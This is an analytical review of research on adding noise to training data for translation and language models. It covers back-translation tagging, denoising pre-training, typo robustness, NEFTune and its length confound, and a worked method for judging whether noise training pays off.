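Back-translation shows that a gain from noisy training data can have little to do with robustness. To improve an English-to-German system, developers train a German-to-English model and use it to translate a large amount of German text. They then pair each machine-made English sentence with its German original and add the pairs to the real training data.

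In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) added 24 million artificial pairs to 5.2 million real ones and compared ways of producing the English side. The usual method, beam search, keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. It raised the average BLEU score on five news tests from 31.00 to 31.78. Dropping, blanking and shuffling words in the beam search output, with the recipe that Caswell and colleagues later adopted, raised the score to 33.43. Sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, gave 33.51.

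Edunov and colleagues suggested that variety explains this. Beam search produces very regular sentences, which a model can fit without learning much. Noise and sampling expose it to a wider range of source sentences, which may make it more robust to natural changes in wording and word order. The best mixture also depended on the type of artificial data. With beam search, it helped to show the model the real pairs more often than their share of the data implied, but noisy or sampled sentences needed no such adjustment.

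Sampling was better than beam search with 640,000 real pairs but worse with 80,000. The German-to-English model trained on the smallest corpus scored only 13.5 BLEU, so its translations were already poor before sampling added randomness. Edunov and colleagues assumed that added noise would also do harm in this setting, but they tested only sampling. Even with larger corpora, the advantage of sampling depended on the test set in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), where sampling from only the most probable words was more consistent.

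Caswell and colleagues proposed instead that noise lets a model recognise machine-made sentences, which have useful targets but also systematic faults, and treat them differently from real ones. To test this, they left the machine-made sentences intact and put a special tag at the start of each. The table gives average BLEU scores over several news tests for German and French, and scores on a single test set for Romanian.

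| Training data | English–German | English–French | English–Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| With back-translations | 33.12 | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| With noisy back-translations | 34.70 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.83 | 34.1 | 33.0 |

The tag did at least as well as the noise in all three languages. In French, unmarked back-translations lowered the score by 3.6 points, and marking them with either the tag or noise turned this loss into a gain. The Romanian results, with only 600,000 real pairs, are direct evidence that added noise did harm, which the earlier study lacked. The case for the tag is weaker there, because on the development set it scored 30.5, better than noise (29.9) but worse than unmarked back-translations (31.6).

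Two further German experiments support the explanation. Noise lowered the score of a model trained on back-translations alone from 31.20 to 30.28, although it should have helped if it provided useful variety. Caswell and colleagues then added noise to the real sentences too, so that it no longer distinguished them from the artificial ones. The score was 32.07, about the same as with real pairs only, and adding the tag raised it to 33.53. Combining the tag with noise on the artificial sentences alone gave 34.52, no better than using either one separately.

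It is less clear why the distinction helps. *Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) found that models trained on large amounts of back-translated text adapt to its peculiarities. They get better at translating text that is itself a translation but may get much worse on original writing. Tagging the back-translated examples prevents this decline. Models with little training data were much less prone to adapting in this way. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) instead interprets the tag as a sign that the target is original writing rather than a translation.

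BLEU may also exaggerate the harm from unmarked data. *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back Translation* argues that BLEU fails to reflect human preferences when the source in a test set is original writing and the reference is therefore a translation. Professional translators found that back-translation improved the output for both original and translated sources, mainly by making it more fluent.

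Edunov's and Caswell's teams measured these gains on ordinary news text, not on damaged input, so the gains aren't evidence of robustness. *DiDi's Machine Translation System for WMT2020* (2020) still credits noise in back-translation with improving both quality and robustness. Noise may well have made the models more robust, but only a test on noisy sentences could show it.

The same confusion can arise whenever only one part of the training data is noised. If a developer corrupts web text but leaves professionally edited text clean, the model can use the noise to tell the two sources apart, and this alone may raise its score on clean text. Corrupting both parts at the same rate removes the clue. If knowing the source is useful to the model, a tag can identify it without corrupting any words. *Robust Machine Translation with Domain Sensitive Pseudo-Sources* (2019) describes a system that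 learned to write French from noisy and clean examples, with a different start symbol for each. Its developers could then use the noisy symbol to generate noisy French as extra training data. Training with tags but no noise shows how much of a gain on clean text comes from telling the sources apart.

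## What added noise still does for large pre-trained models

Most of the translation models in the earlier experiments started from random weights and trained on a limited number of mostly clean sentence pairs. A large pre-trained model trains on far more text before fine-tuning. Much of that text comes from the web, so it probably already contains many common misspellings, and adding noise deliberately may help little. Some of these models also trained on deliberately damaged text, although for a purpose other than robustness.

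### Pre-training by repairing damaged text

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, pre-trained an encoder-decoder transformer by damaging documents and having it write out the originals. This needs no human labels, because the undamaged text is the target. They compared five kinds of damage:

- Masking replaces random tokens with a blank symbol.
- Deletion removes random tokens, so the model also has to work out where they were.
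- Infilling replaces runs of tokens, three long on average, with a single blank, so the model has to work out how many are missing.
- Shuffling puts the sentences of a document in random order.
- Rotation makes the document begin at a random token and moves the part before it to the end.

Infilling might turn "the whale sleeps under the ice" into "the whale ___ ice". After fine-tuning on a question-answering test, the model pre-trained with infilling scored an F1 of 90.8 out of 100. Masking and deletion each gave 90.4, shuffling 85.4 and rotation 77.2. For their large model, Lewis and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens and shuffled all the sentences.

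T5, another encoder-decoder model, outputs only the missing pieces instead of the whole text, which makes training faster. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared four corruption rates for T5. GLUE averages several language-understanding tasks, SQuAD is a question-answering test, and the last three columns are BLEU scores for translation from English.

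| Tokens corrupted | GLUE | SQuAD | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.82 | 80.38 | 26.87 | 39.28 | 27.44 |
| 15% | 83.28 | 80.88 | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| 25% | 83.00 | 80.96 | 27.04 | 39.83 | 27.47 |
| 50% | 81.27 | 79.80 | 27.01 | 39.90 | 27.49 |

The rate made little difference except at 50%, which lowered the first two scores but not the translation scores. T5's developers settled on 15%, partly because BERT, an earlier model, had used that rate. These rates aren't a guide to how much noise to add for robustness. In repair training, the model predicts the missing words, so a higher rate gives it more to learn from each text. Fine-tuning then uses undamaged input.

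Repair training also doesn't give a model practice with typing errors, because special markers replace the missing text and show exactly where the damage is, while typos are unmarked. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model trained only on this task has never seen natural text without these markers.

Even so, mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, was the most robust model tested in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), which used over 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia's edit histories. BLOOM and Falcon, which have no separate encoder, were more vulnerable. The study gives mT5's huge training set as the likely reason. According to *MT6* (2021), mT5 was also pre-trained on the same repair task as T5, using web text in 101 languages. The models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether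 the repair task contributed to mT5's robustness.

Untidy training text can also make a model worse. T5's developers pre-trained a model on web text without their usual filters, which remove duplicates, offensive pages and text that isn't in sentences. The model did worse on every task, by 0.43 BLEU on translation into German and by 1.82 points on GLUE. They didn't test it on misspelt input, where the unfiltered text might have helped.

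### More robust translation without deliberate noise

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared four kinds of translation system. The OPUS models are small transformers, with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for translation. The fourth is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose size and training data are unknown. None of the open models had training designed to make it robust.

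The test added four kinds of typing error to between 10% and 100% of the words in the source text. Peters and Martins then fitted a straight line to the loss in COMET score:

COMET points lost ≈ slope × share of damaged words

The slope is therefore the expected loss when every word contains an error. The table gives it for English to French.

| Model | COMET on clean text | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
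|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 71.02 | 64.33 | 47.42 | 73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 21.81 | 21.56 | 3.60 | 25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 18.70 | 18.64 | 2.88 | 27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 4.46 | 7.32 | 1.32 | 8.17 |

On clean text the four models score within about a point of each other, so a developer couldn't tell from those scores how differently they handle typos. With swapped letters in a tenth of the words, the line predicts a loss of 7.1 points for OPUS, 2.2 for NLLB and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. The differences are similar in the other languages, although GPT-3.5 is much less robust when translating from Korean, with a slope of 20.89 for swaps.

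Neither size nor multilingual training is enough by itself to make a model robust to typos. Peters and Martins compared two multilingual models of nearly the same size. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the 3.3-billion version, but M2M with 1.2 billion suffered almost as much as OPUS, the smallest model and the only one limited to a single language pair. Peters and Martins don't establish why the models differ. Their results are consistent with the idea that models learn to handle typos from web text that contains errors, but they don't test it, because they didn't vary how many errors the training text contained.

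The larger models also did better on real social media text. Peters and Martins used posts, mostly from Twitter, that people had corrected by hand, and compared each model's translations of the original and corrected versions. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the original posts were nonstandard. For English to German, the originals scored lower than the corrected versions by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5, according to a model that estimates translation quality without a reference. The two versions of each post differ only in the corrections, so this comparison is better evidence about noise than one between social media and news would be.

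Correcting the source text before translation, a common alternative to noise training, helped weak models most. When at least half the words contained errors, a neural spelling corrector raised the COMET score of OPUS by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. On Reddit posts, where about 2% of the English words are misspelt, correction lowered every model's score by at least a point. The corrector introduced mistakes of its own, and the posts contained too few errors for its fixes to outweigh them.

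Peters and Martins didn't train any of the models on noise, so their results don't show how much it would still help. Training on random letter edits recovered half the lost BLEU for Karpukhin and colleagues' small German model. NLLB and Tower still lose around 20 COMET points when every word has two letters swapped, which leaves some room for improvement, though few people make that many typos.

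### What one wrong letter does to the tokens

A misspelt word such as "whzle" usually breaks into several tokens. Tao and colleagues measured this disturbance with token-edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn the clean text into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean text. Replacing 10% of characters at random changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as removing 10% of words, depending on the tokenizer. When both rates were higher, the ratio fell to about four.

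The ratio partly reflects how the two rates are counted, since a character rate of 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words. Tao and colleagues report that one wrong character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one missing word changes 1.0 to 1.7. By this measure, a single typo is less than four times as disruptive as a missing word. It may also do less harm to the meaning, because for the same change in tokens, a word edit moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit.

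The study covered nine models that turn sentences into vectors and 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the sentence models, quality fell roughly exponentially with the noise rate ε:

quality at ε / quality on clean text ≈ exp(−k × ε)

Under word dropout, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models. With a k of 1.5, a model should keep 64% of its clean score when 30% of the words are missing, and the measured values were 63% to 65%. Under character noise, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The standard deviation between the models' curves, divided by the mean, was 2.2% for word dropout and 14.2% for character noise. For the language models, it was 2.0% and 4.8%.

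Several experiments suggest that the tokenizer is one cause of the larger spread. Among sentence models with the same tokenizer, the spread under character noise fell from 14.2% to between 5.6% and 8.6%. Tao and colleagues also kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped them into longer blocks in fewer words, which halved the token-edit distance and reduced the spread from 14.3% to 5.6%. After the same fine-tuning, a model that reads single characters, and so has no larger tokens to break, kept 70% of its clean score at 10% character noise, while three models with ordinary tokenizers kept 49% to 55%.

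Larger language models were not more stable under character noise in tests by Tao and colleagues, who compared the probabilities a model gives to the next token after a clean text and after a noisy one. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 0.306 for the instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters to 0.362 for the one with 72 billion. This is consistent with the better scores of large models elsewhere, because a large shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. But it is a reason to test large models under noise instead of assuming that their size makes them robust.

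### Training language models on misspelt prompts

Tao and colleagues also tried to make language models more robust with noise. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to classify texts, replacing characters in some of the inputs, and fine-tuned the same models on clean inputs for comparison. They don't state what share of the inputs they corrupted, so the study can't be used to recommend an amount of noise. They trained all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but for the 7-billion model they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. The AG-News task is to sort texts into four news topics, and the SST-2 task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent after clean training, then after noisy training.

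| Model and task | Clean test | 10% of characters | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG-News | 67 / 68 | 67 / 69 | 62 / 67 | 46 / 59 |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | 90 / 87 | 79 / 77 | 71 / 68 | 57 / 62 |
| 7B, AG-News | 76 / 72 | 76 / 73 | 76 / 71 | 61 / 66 |
| 7B, SST-2 | 91 / 91 | 83 / 88 | 71 / 77 | 55 / 74 |

The paper's headline claim of up to 19% better accuracy with clean performance preserved comes from the bottom right of this table, where accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Random guessing would score about 50% there. At this noise rate, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error, far more than in almost any real text. Clean accuracy held up in only two of the four rows, where training on noise also helped with mild noise. In the other two, clean accuracy fell by three and four points, and the model trained on noise was also worse at every noise level up to 20%.

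Whether a model gains from added noise may depend on how robust it already is. In an experiment separate from the instruction tuning in the table, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned already-trained language models on character noise. They measured how often the most probable next token stayed the same when 10% of the characters were wrong, which shows stability but not correctness. Models that started above 60% didn't improve, while models that started below 50% gained 7 to 16 points.

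Such late fine-tuning is also easy to get wrong. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the stability measure seemed to improve, but task accuracy fell to almost zero. At a tenth of that rate, the model kept its clean accuracy, and the gain on SST-2 was 5 to 8 points. This casts some doubt on another of the paper's results, in which further training on noisy text cut the average divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. A model that has forgotten its tasks can still have low divergence, so the drop alone doesn't show that the training helped.

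### Noisy instructions and noisy fine-tuning data

Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to make it robust by itself. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised scores on several tasks but did not reduce the damage from typos, especially at higher typo rates. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) therefore corrupted the instructions in about 123,000 examples, using six kinds of noise that included misspellings and missing, shuffled or replaced words. Most kinds changed a quarter of the words in an instruction. They did not alter the material an instruction referred to, such as a paragraph to shorten.

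The table gives accuracy in per cent when every test instruction is noisy. MMLU tests factual knowledge, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The columns show the model before instruction tuning, after tuning on clean instructions, and after tuning on only noisy ones.

| Model | MMLU: before | Clean | Noisy | BBH: before | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
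| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains from noise are smaller than the variation between runs, which was often half a point or more. The clearest exceptions are Llama 70B, which gained 1.4 points on MMLU, and Qwen 7B, which gained 3.2 on BBH. However, clean tuning had lowered Qwen 7B's score by 4.3 points, so the noise recovered most of that loss but not all of it. Qwen 72B hardly changed, although Alajrami and colleagues write that both of the largest models benefit substantially. The results on their third benchmark, school arithmetic, are hard to interpret. Qwen 7B scored about 13% when a quarter of the instructions were noisy and about 43% when all of them were, which suggests a fault in the scoring.

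Noisy instructions did no clear harm, and even fully shuffled ones did not hinder the training of Llama 8B. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that models can often infer the task from the accompanying material. If so, instructions would be one of the safest places to add noise, but models would learn little from it.

Errors in other parts of the fine-tuning data had similarly small effects, as long as the answers were correct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples for three models. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-French translation with 40% of the examples corrupted.

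| Model | Clean data | Typos in source | Grammar errors in source | Unrelated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.08 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 44.80 | 44.48 | 44.18 | 42.68 |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.95 | 52.04 | 52.66 | 50.37 |

Typos and grammar errors at this rate changed the two newer models' scores by less than a point, and sometimes raised them. Wrong targets did more harm, as they had in older translation models, but Llama-2 lost only 1.6 points when 40% of its targets were unrelated sentences. GPT-2, which could already barely translate, lost almost two thirds of its score. Some of the study's other results are erratic. For example, Llama-2 classified sentiment better with 30% of its labels reversed (95.12%) than with correct labels (94.12%), so small differences here may be due to chance. The scores also measure only how errors in the data affect a model, not whether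 it can read misspelt input afterwards.

### Noise in the word vectors

The best-known gain from noise in a large language model came from vectors instead of text. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random numbers to the vectors that represent the tokens during instruction tuning:

noisy value = original value + α / √(L × d) × u

Here L is the number of tokens in the example, d is the number of values in each vector, and u is a fresh random number between −1 and 1 for every value. The average of u² is 1/3, so the noise for the whole example has a length of about α/√3, or 2.9 for an α of 5. With the same α, 512 tokens and 4,096 values per vector, no value changes by more than 0.0035. Each token gets less noise in longer examples, with half as much in a 400-token example as in a 100-token one.

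This noise changes the input much less than a typo does. Jain and colleagues found that the nearest token to each noisy vector in their training data was always the original token for any α up to 15, the highest value they used in training. They also tested the models on ordinary prompts, so their gains reflect regularization rather than better handling of damaged input.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of the tested model's answers that GPT-4 rates as better. The table shows the win rate and average answer length in characters for LLaMA-2 7B after fine-tuning on each of four datasets.

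| Training data | Win rate without noise | With noise | Length without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, a method that saves memory by training added weights on a compressed model. With ChatGPT as the judge, the best setting raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca from 26.71% to 31.43%. The reported gains may be slightly too high because the team tried three values of α and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score.

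Jain and colleagues think the noise stops a model from copying the style of its fine-tuning data too closely. The model trained with noise fitted the Alpaca data less well but had a slightly lower loss on another dataset. Its answers to training prompts also shared fewer words and phrases with the reference answers. This would explain why noise helped most in fine-tuning on Alpaca, where the reference answers average only 270 characters and a model that imitates them will be brief.

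But the answers also became much longer, and GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers. To see how much length mattered, the team made a LLaMA-1 model trained on Alpaca without noise write longer answers.

| Method | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.36% | 375 |
| No stopping before 250 tokens | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| Prompt asks for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01% | 621 |
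| Noise in training | 61.99% | 1,058 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that length can't account for the whole gain, but their comparison is less decisive than it looks. A model that isn't allowed to stop when it has finished will probably pad its answer, so the second row is a weak test. The prompt alone produced more than half of the improvement, with answers still only about 60% as long as those of the model trained with noise. The comparison doesn't show what a good answer of 1,058 characters would have scored. There is better evidence that length isn't the only cause: Gaussian noise produced even longer answers than uniform noise but slightly lower win rates on all three datasets tested.

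The team also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the model trained with noise in 88 cases and the ordinary one in 30, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, its win rate was 74.6%, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison. The human result supports a real improvement, though the judges had invented the method and people often favour longer answers too. The lower human figure also suggests that GPT-4's ratings overstated the gain.

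A later version of AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate for length, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the adjustment needs both long and short answers from each model. If one model always writes more than the baseline, we can't estimate how good its answers would be at the same length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

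Follow-up work has built on NEFTune more than it has tested it. *SymNoise* (2023) changed the form of the noise and again got longer answers with no more repetition than before, so it is again unclear whether the gains come from length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) used NEFTune with an α of 5, but it was studying the effect of fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the resulting model when the competing models wrote answers of similar length. The NEFTune result needs a similar control for length, but this comparison tested the choice of training examples, not the noise.

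## Checking whether the noise helped

A model trained on noise nearly always gets better at handling that same noise, so an improvement there is weak evidence about real use. A fuller check has five steps:

1. Measure how often real input contains errors, and how many.
2. Test every candidate on clean text, on the training noise, on an unfamiliar kind of noise and on real errors.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.
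4. Weight the scores by how often each kind of input will occur.
5. Compare the best candidate with a model trained on clean text that reads automatically corrected input.

### Measuring the errors in real input

An average error rate over all the text doesn't show what share of inputs contain errors or how high the error rate is within those inputs. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) prints two extracts from scanned 18th-century books. One has 4% of its characters wrong and is easy to read, while the other has 19% wrong and is largely illegible. If a fifth of a collection had the second extract's error rate and the rest were perfect, the average would also be about 4%.

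Error rates also differ between groups of writers. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) counted the corrections in several text collections. In Czech, 5.8% of words needed a change in texts by native-speaking pupils, 15.6% in web discussions and 22.1% in learners' essays. A published error rate is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on a sample of text from the system's own users.

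The sample can be small, but this leaves some uncertainty. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen inputs contain errors, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%. One part of the sample can guide the design of the training noise, and the rest should stay unseen until the final test. Náplava and colleagues separated their training and test error statistics in this way.

### Choosing the test texts

A test on clean data shows how much the noise hurts ordinary performance, and a test on the training noise shows whether the model learned anything from it. A test on an unfamiliar kind of noise shows whether the benefit extends beyond the errors generated by one program. Real errors matter most, but they are scarce and usually mixed together, so testing on them seldom reveals why a model fails.

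The kind of noise used in a test can change the result a lot. Zhao and colleagues gave a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters school arithmetic problems with typos in 40% of the words. It scored 26.0 with random letter edits, 36.2 with real misspellings from Wikipedia and 42.7 with typos based on keyboard layouts. In translation with 10% typos, the three scores were all between 35.2 and 35.5.

Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types, but they found exceptions. When text was put entirely in lower case, the F1 score of a system that finds names fell by more than 30 points in English and Czech, but by only 9 in German, where ordinary nouns are capitalized too.

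Japanese has errors that English tests wouldn't include. People type the sounds of a word in Roman letters and software converts them to Japanese characters, so typing "sanak" for "sanka" (participation) produces a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven language models on five kinds of typo. Swapped and wrong keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong word from several that sound the same had relatively little effect. A developer who tested only wrong word choices might conclude that typos hardly matter.

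Small test sets make such comparisons less precise. Mibayashi and Ohshima used 128 questions from each of three benchmarks, and an accuracy of 50% on 128 questions has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Giving every model the same damaged questions makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually hard set affects them all.

COMET also takes the source sentence as input, so errors in the source could change the score of an identical translation. Peters and Martins avoided this by giving the translation models the noisy source but COMET the clean one.

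### A grid of training and test noise

Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, survives largely in old manuscripts with gaps and hard-to-read letters. In *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, Chaoui and Khoury (2025) fine-tuned two translation models on Coptic Bible verses, each paired with three French versions. Helsinki, a multilingual model with 248 million parameters, had already been trained on Bible translations, including Coptic and French ones. Hiero, with 484 million parameters, had been trained to translate hieroglyphs into English and German.

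They trained each model at five noise levels and tested every version at the same five levels. The level is the share of verses that the program corrupts. Within a corrupted verse, each Coptic character has a 2% chance of deletion, a 2% chance of changing places with a neighbour and a 10% chance of replacement by a similar-looking letter. The chance that at least one of these happens is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 13.6%

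The true figure is somewhat lower because some letters have no look-alike on the program's list. A level of 100% therefore means that every verse contains errors, but about six in seven characters are unchanged. About half of five-letter words would contain an error.

The table gives COMET scores on four books of the New Testament that the team left out of fine-tuning. The scores here run from 0 to 1, so 0.01 equals one point on the scale used for the models in earlier sections.

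| Model | Test level | Trained at 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 0% | 0.731 | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.719 |
| Helsinki | 10% | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| Helsinki | 30% | 0.679 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.709 |
| Helsinki | 50% | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| Helsinki | 100% | 0.579 | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.683 | 0.688 |
| Hiero | 0% | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.668 |
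| Hiero | 10% | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Hiero | 30% | 0.619 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| Hiero | 50% | 0.582 | 0.630 | 0.643 | 0.647 | 0.650 |
| Hiero | 100% | 0.486 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.629 |

### The break-even share

Suppose a developer has to choose between the Helsinki model trained on clean verses and the one trained entirely on corrupted verses. The second scores 0.012 lower on clean text (0.719 against 0.731) and 0.109 higher on fully corrupted text (0.688 against 0.579). Its average score is higher once the share of corrupted verses exceeds:

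0.012 / (0.109 + 0.012) ≈ 9.9%

The grid confirms this, because both models score 0.717 when 10% of the test verses are corrupted. The same calculation gives 8.9% for Hiero, whose two models also tie at 10% corruption, with 0.665 each.

This works because a COMET score for a whole test set is an average over its verses, so a set with 10% corrupted verses should score about nine tenths of the clean score plus one tenth of the fully corrupted score. The break-even share depends somewhat on the metric. The three other metrics that Chaoui and Khoury report put it between 8.5% and 14.3% for Helsinki. If a sample of 400 inputs puts the real share of corrupted inputs between 7% and 13%, there is no clear reason to prefer either model.

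The developer can also choose a noise level between these extremes. Corrupting 10% of the training verses did not lower Helsinki's score on clean text, which was 0.733, compared with 0.731 after training on clean verses alone. On fully corrupted text, the model trained with 10% corruption scored 0.665, recovering 0.086 of the 0.152 lost by the model trained on clean verses, or 57%. Training only on corrupted verses recovers 72%. With about 66,000 training pairs, even 10% corruption provides more than 6,000 corrupted examples.

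Hiero recovered 54% of its loss with the same amount of training noise, but did 0.003 worse on clean text. Training with noise therefore gives it a net benefit once more than about 3% of verses are corrupted. In both models, the first tenth of the noise brought most of the benefit.

### Is 50% the best amount?

Chaoui and Khoury recommend corrupting half the training verses as a general compromise, and they released both models trained at this level. The choice is reasonable, but the grid doesn't show that 50% is better than 30% or 100%. Averaged over the five test levels, Helsinki scores 0.7072 with 30% training noise, 0.7068 with 50% and 0.7070 with 100%, while Hiero scores 0.6540, 0.6550 and 0.6538.

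Such an average also assumes that all five test levels are equally likely. A developer who knows the share of corrupted verses can instead weight the clean and fully corrupted scores accordingly. For Helsinki, training at 10% then scores highest when fewer than about 36% of verses are corrupted, and training at 100% scores highest when more than about 44% are. Between those shares, training at 50% scores highest, but only by about 0.0005 COMET points on this scale.

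Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Chaoui and Khoury give one score for each combination and report no repeated runs or significance tests. One gap in the grid suggests how much scores can vary. For the Helsinki model trained on clean verses, a weighted average of its scores on clean and fully corrupted verses predicts 0.685 at a test level of 30%, but the measured score is 0.679. The same model produced all the translations, so training can't explain the gap. It probably reflects which verses the program happened to corrupt.

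Training each model several times with different seeds would show how much its scores vary from run to run. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.003. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.0042, as large as most of the differences between neighbouring training levels. Averaging five runs per level reduces it to 0.0019. On fully corrupted verses, the large gap between clean training and training with any amount of noise would be clear even with one run per level.

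A complete check repeats the experiment with both different draws of noise and new training runs, and it should be clear which of these the seeds control. Náplava and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds, but they mention this where they describe how errors are added to the text, so the seeds may have changed only the noise.

The Coptic study has two other gaps that more runs wouldn't fill. First, the error rate within a corrupted verse never changes. At a level of 30%, about 4% of all characters have errors. A manuscript with a 4% error rate on every page would have the same average, but the models might handle it differently. Chaoui and Khoury cite a study in which character recognition on old texts was only 62% accurate, far worse than their simulated damage. Second, the same program made the training and test errors, so the study doesn't test the models on unfamiliar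 noise or real manuscript damage.

### Scores that mislead

Papers often report how much of its clean score a model loses under noise. A model can seem more robust by this measure and still translate worse. In the extreme case, a model that gave the same useless answer to every input would lose nothing. Hiero trained entirely on corrupted verses loses 5.8% of its clean COMET score when every test verse is corrupted, while Helsinki trained at 10% loses 9.3%. Yet Helsinki scores higher on both clean verses (0.733 against 0.668) and corrupted ones (0.665 against 0.629).

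A single metric can also rise because of a side effect of the training. In the telephone experiment of Sperber and colleagues, noise that only deleted words raised BLEU partly by making translations longer. A similar problem arose when Chaoui and Khoury compared training on one French Bible with training on all three. On verses from the Crampon version, training on that version alone gave a higher METEOR score (0.583 against 0.513) but a slightly lower COMET score (0.715 against 0.723). METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms. The Crampon-only model had learned one translator's vocabulary, which can raise METEOR without improving the translation.

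Testing a model on the same kind of noise it was trained on tends to overstate its robustness, as it did for Nishimwe and colleagues' sentence encoder. Even a gain on real misspellings may not extend to other text, and Karpukhin and colleagues found no consistent gain on Reddit posts. The 72% recovery in the Coptic grid is therefore best read as an upper limit for real manuscripts.

### Correcting the input instead

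Unlike noise training, automatic correction leaves the translation model unchanged, so it also works with commercial systems that a developer can't retrain.

Náplava and colleagues compared the two approaches. They trained a large Czech-to-English transformer on clean text, and another for the same number of steps on a mixture of clean text and text with generated errors. The generator imitated missing accents, misspellings, wrong endings, punctuation mistakes and other errors, at rates taken from real corrected text. In the other approach, a separate grammar correction model edited the input before the clean-trained model translated it. They tested both approaches on 2,223 faulty sentences that people had typed into a translation website, and on versions corrected by hand. The table gives BLEU scores.

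| System | Original sentences | Sentences corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Noise training | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction, then clean-trained model | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 7.6 points. Noise training recovered 3.7 of those points, almost half, while automatic correction recovered only 0.8. Both methods lowered the score on correct sentences by about half a point. Noise training matches clean training overall when about 10% of the input resembles these faulty sentences. That is close to the figure for Coptic, though probably by coincidence.

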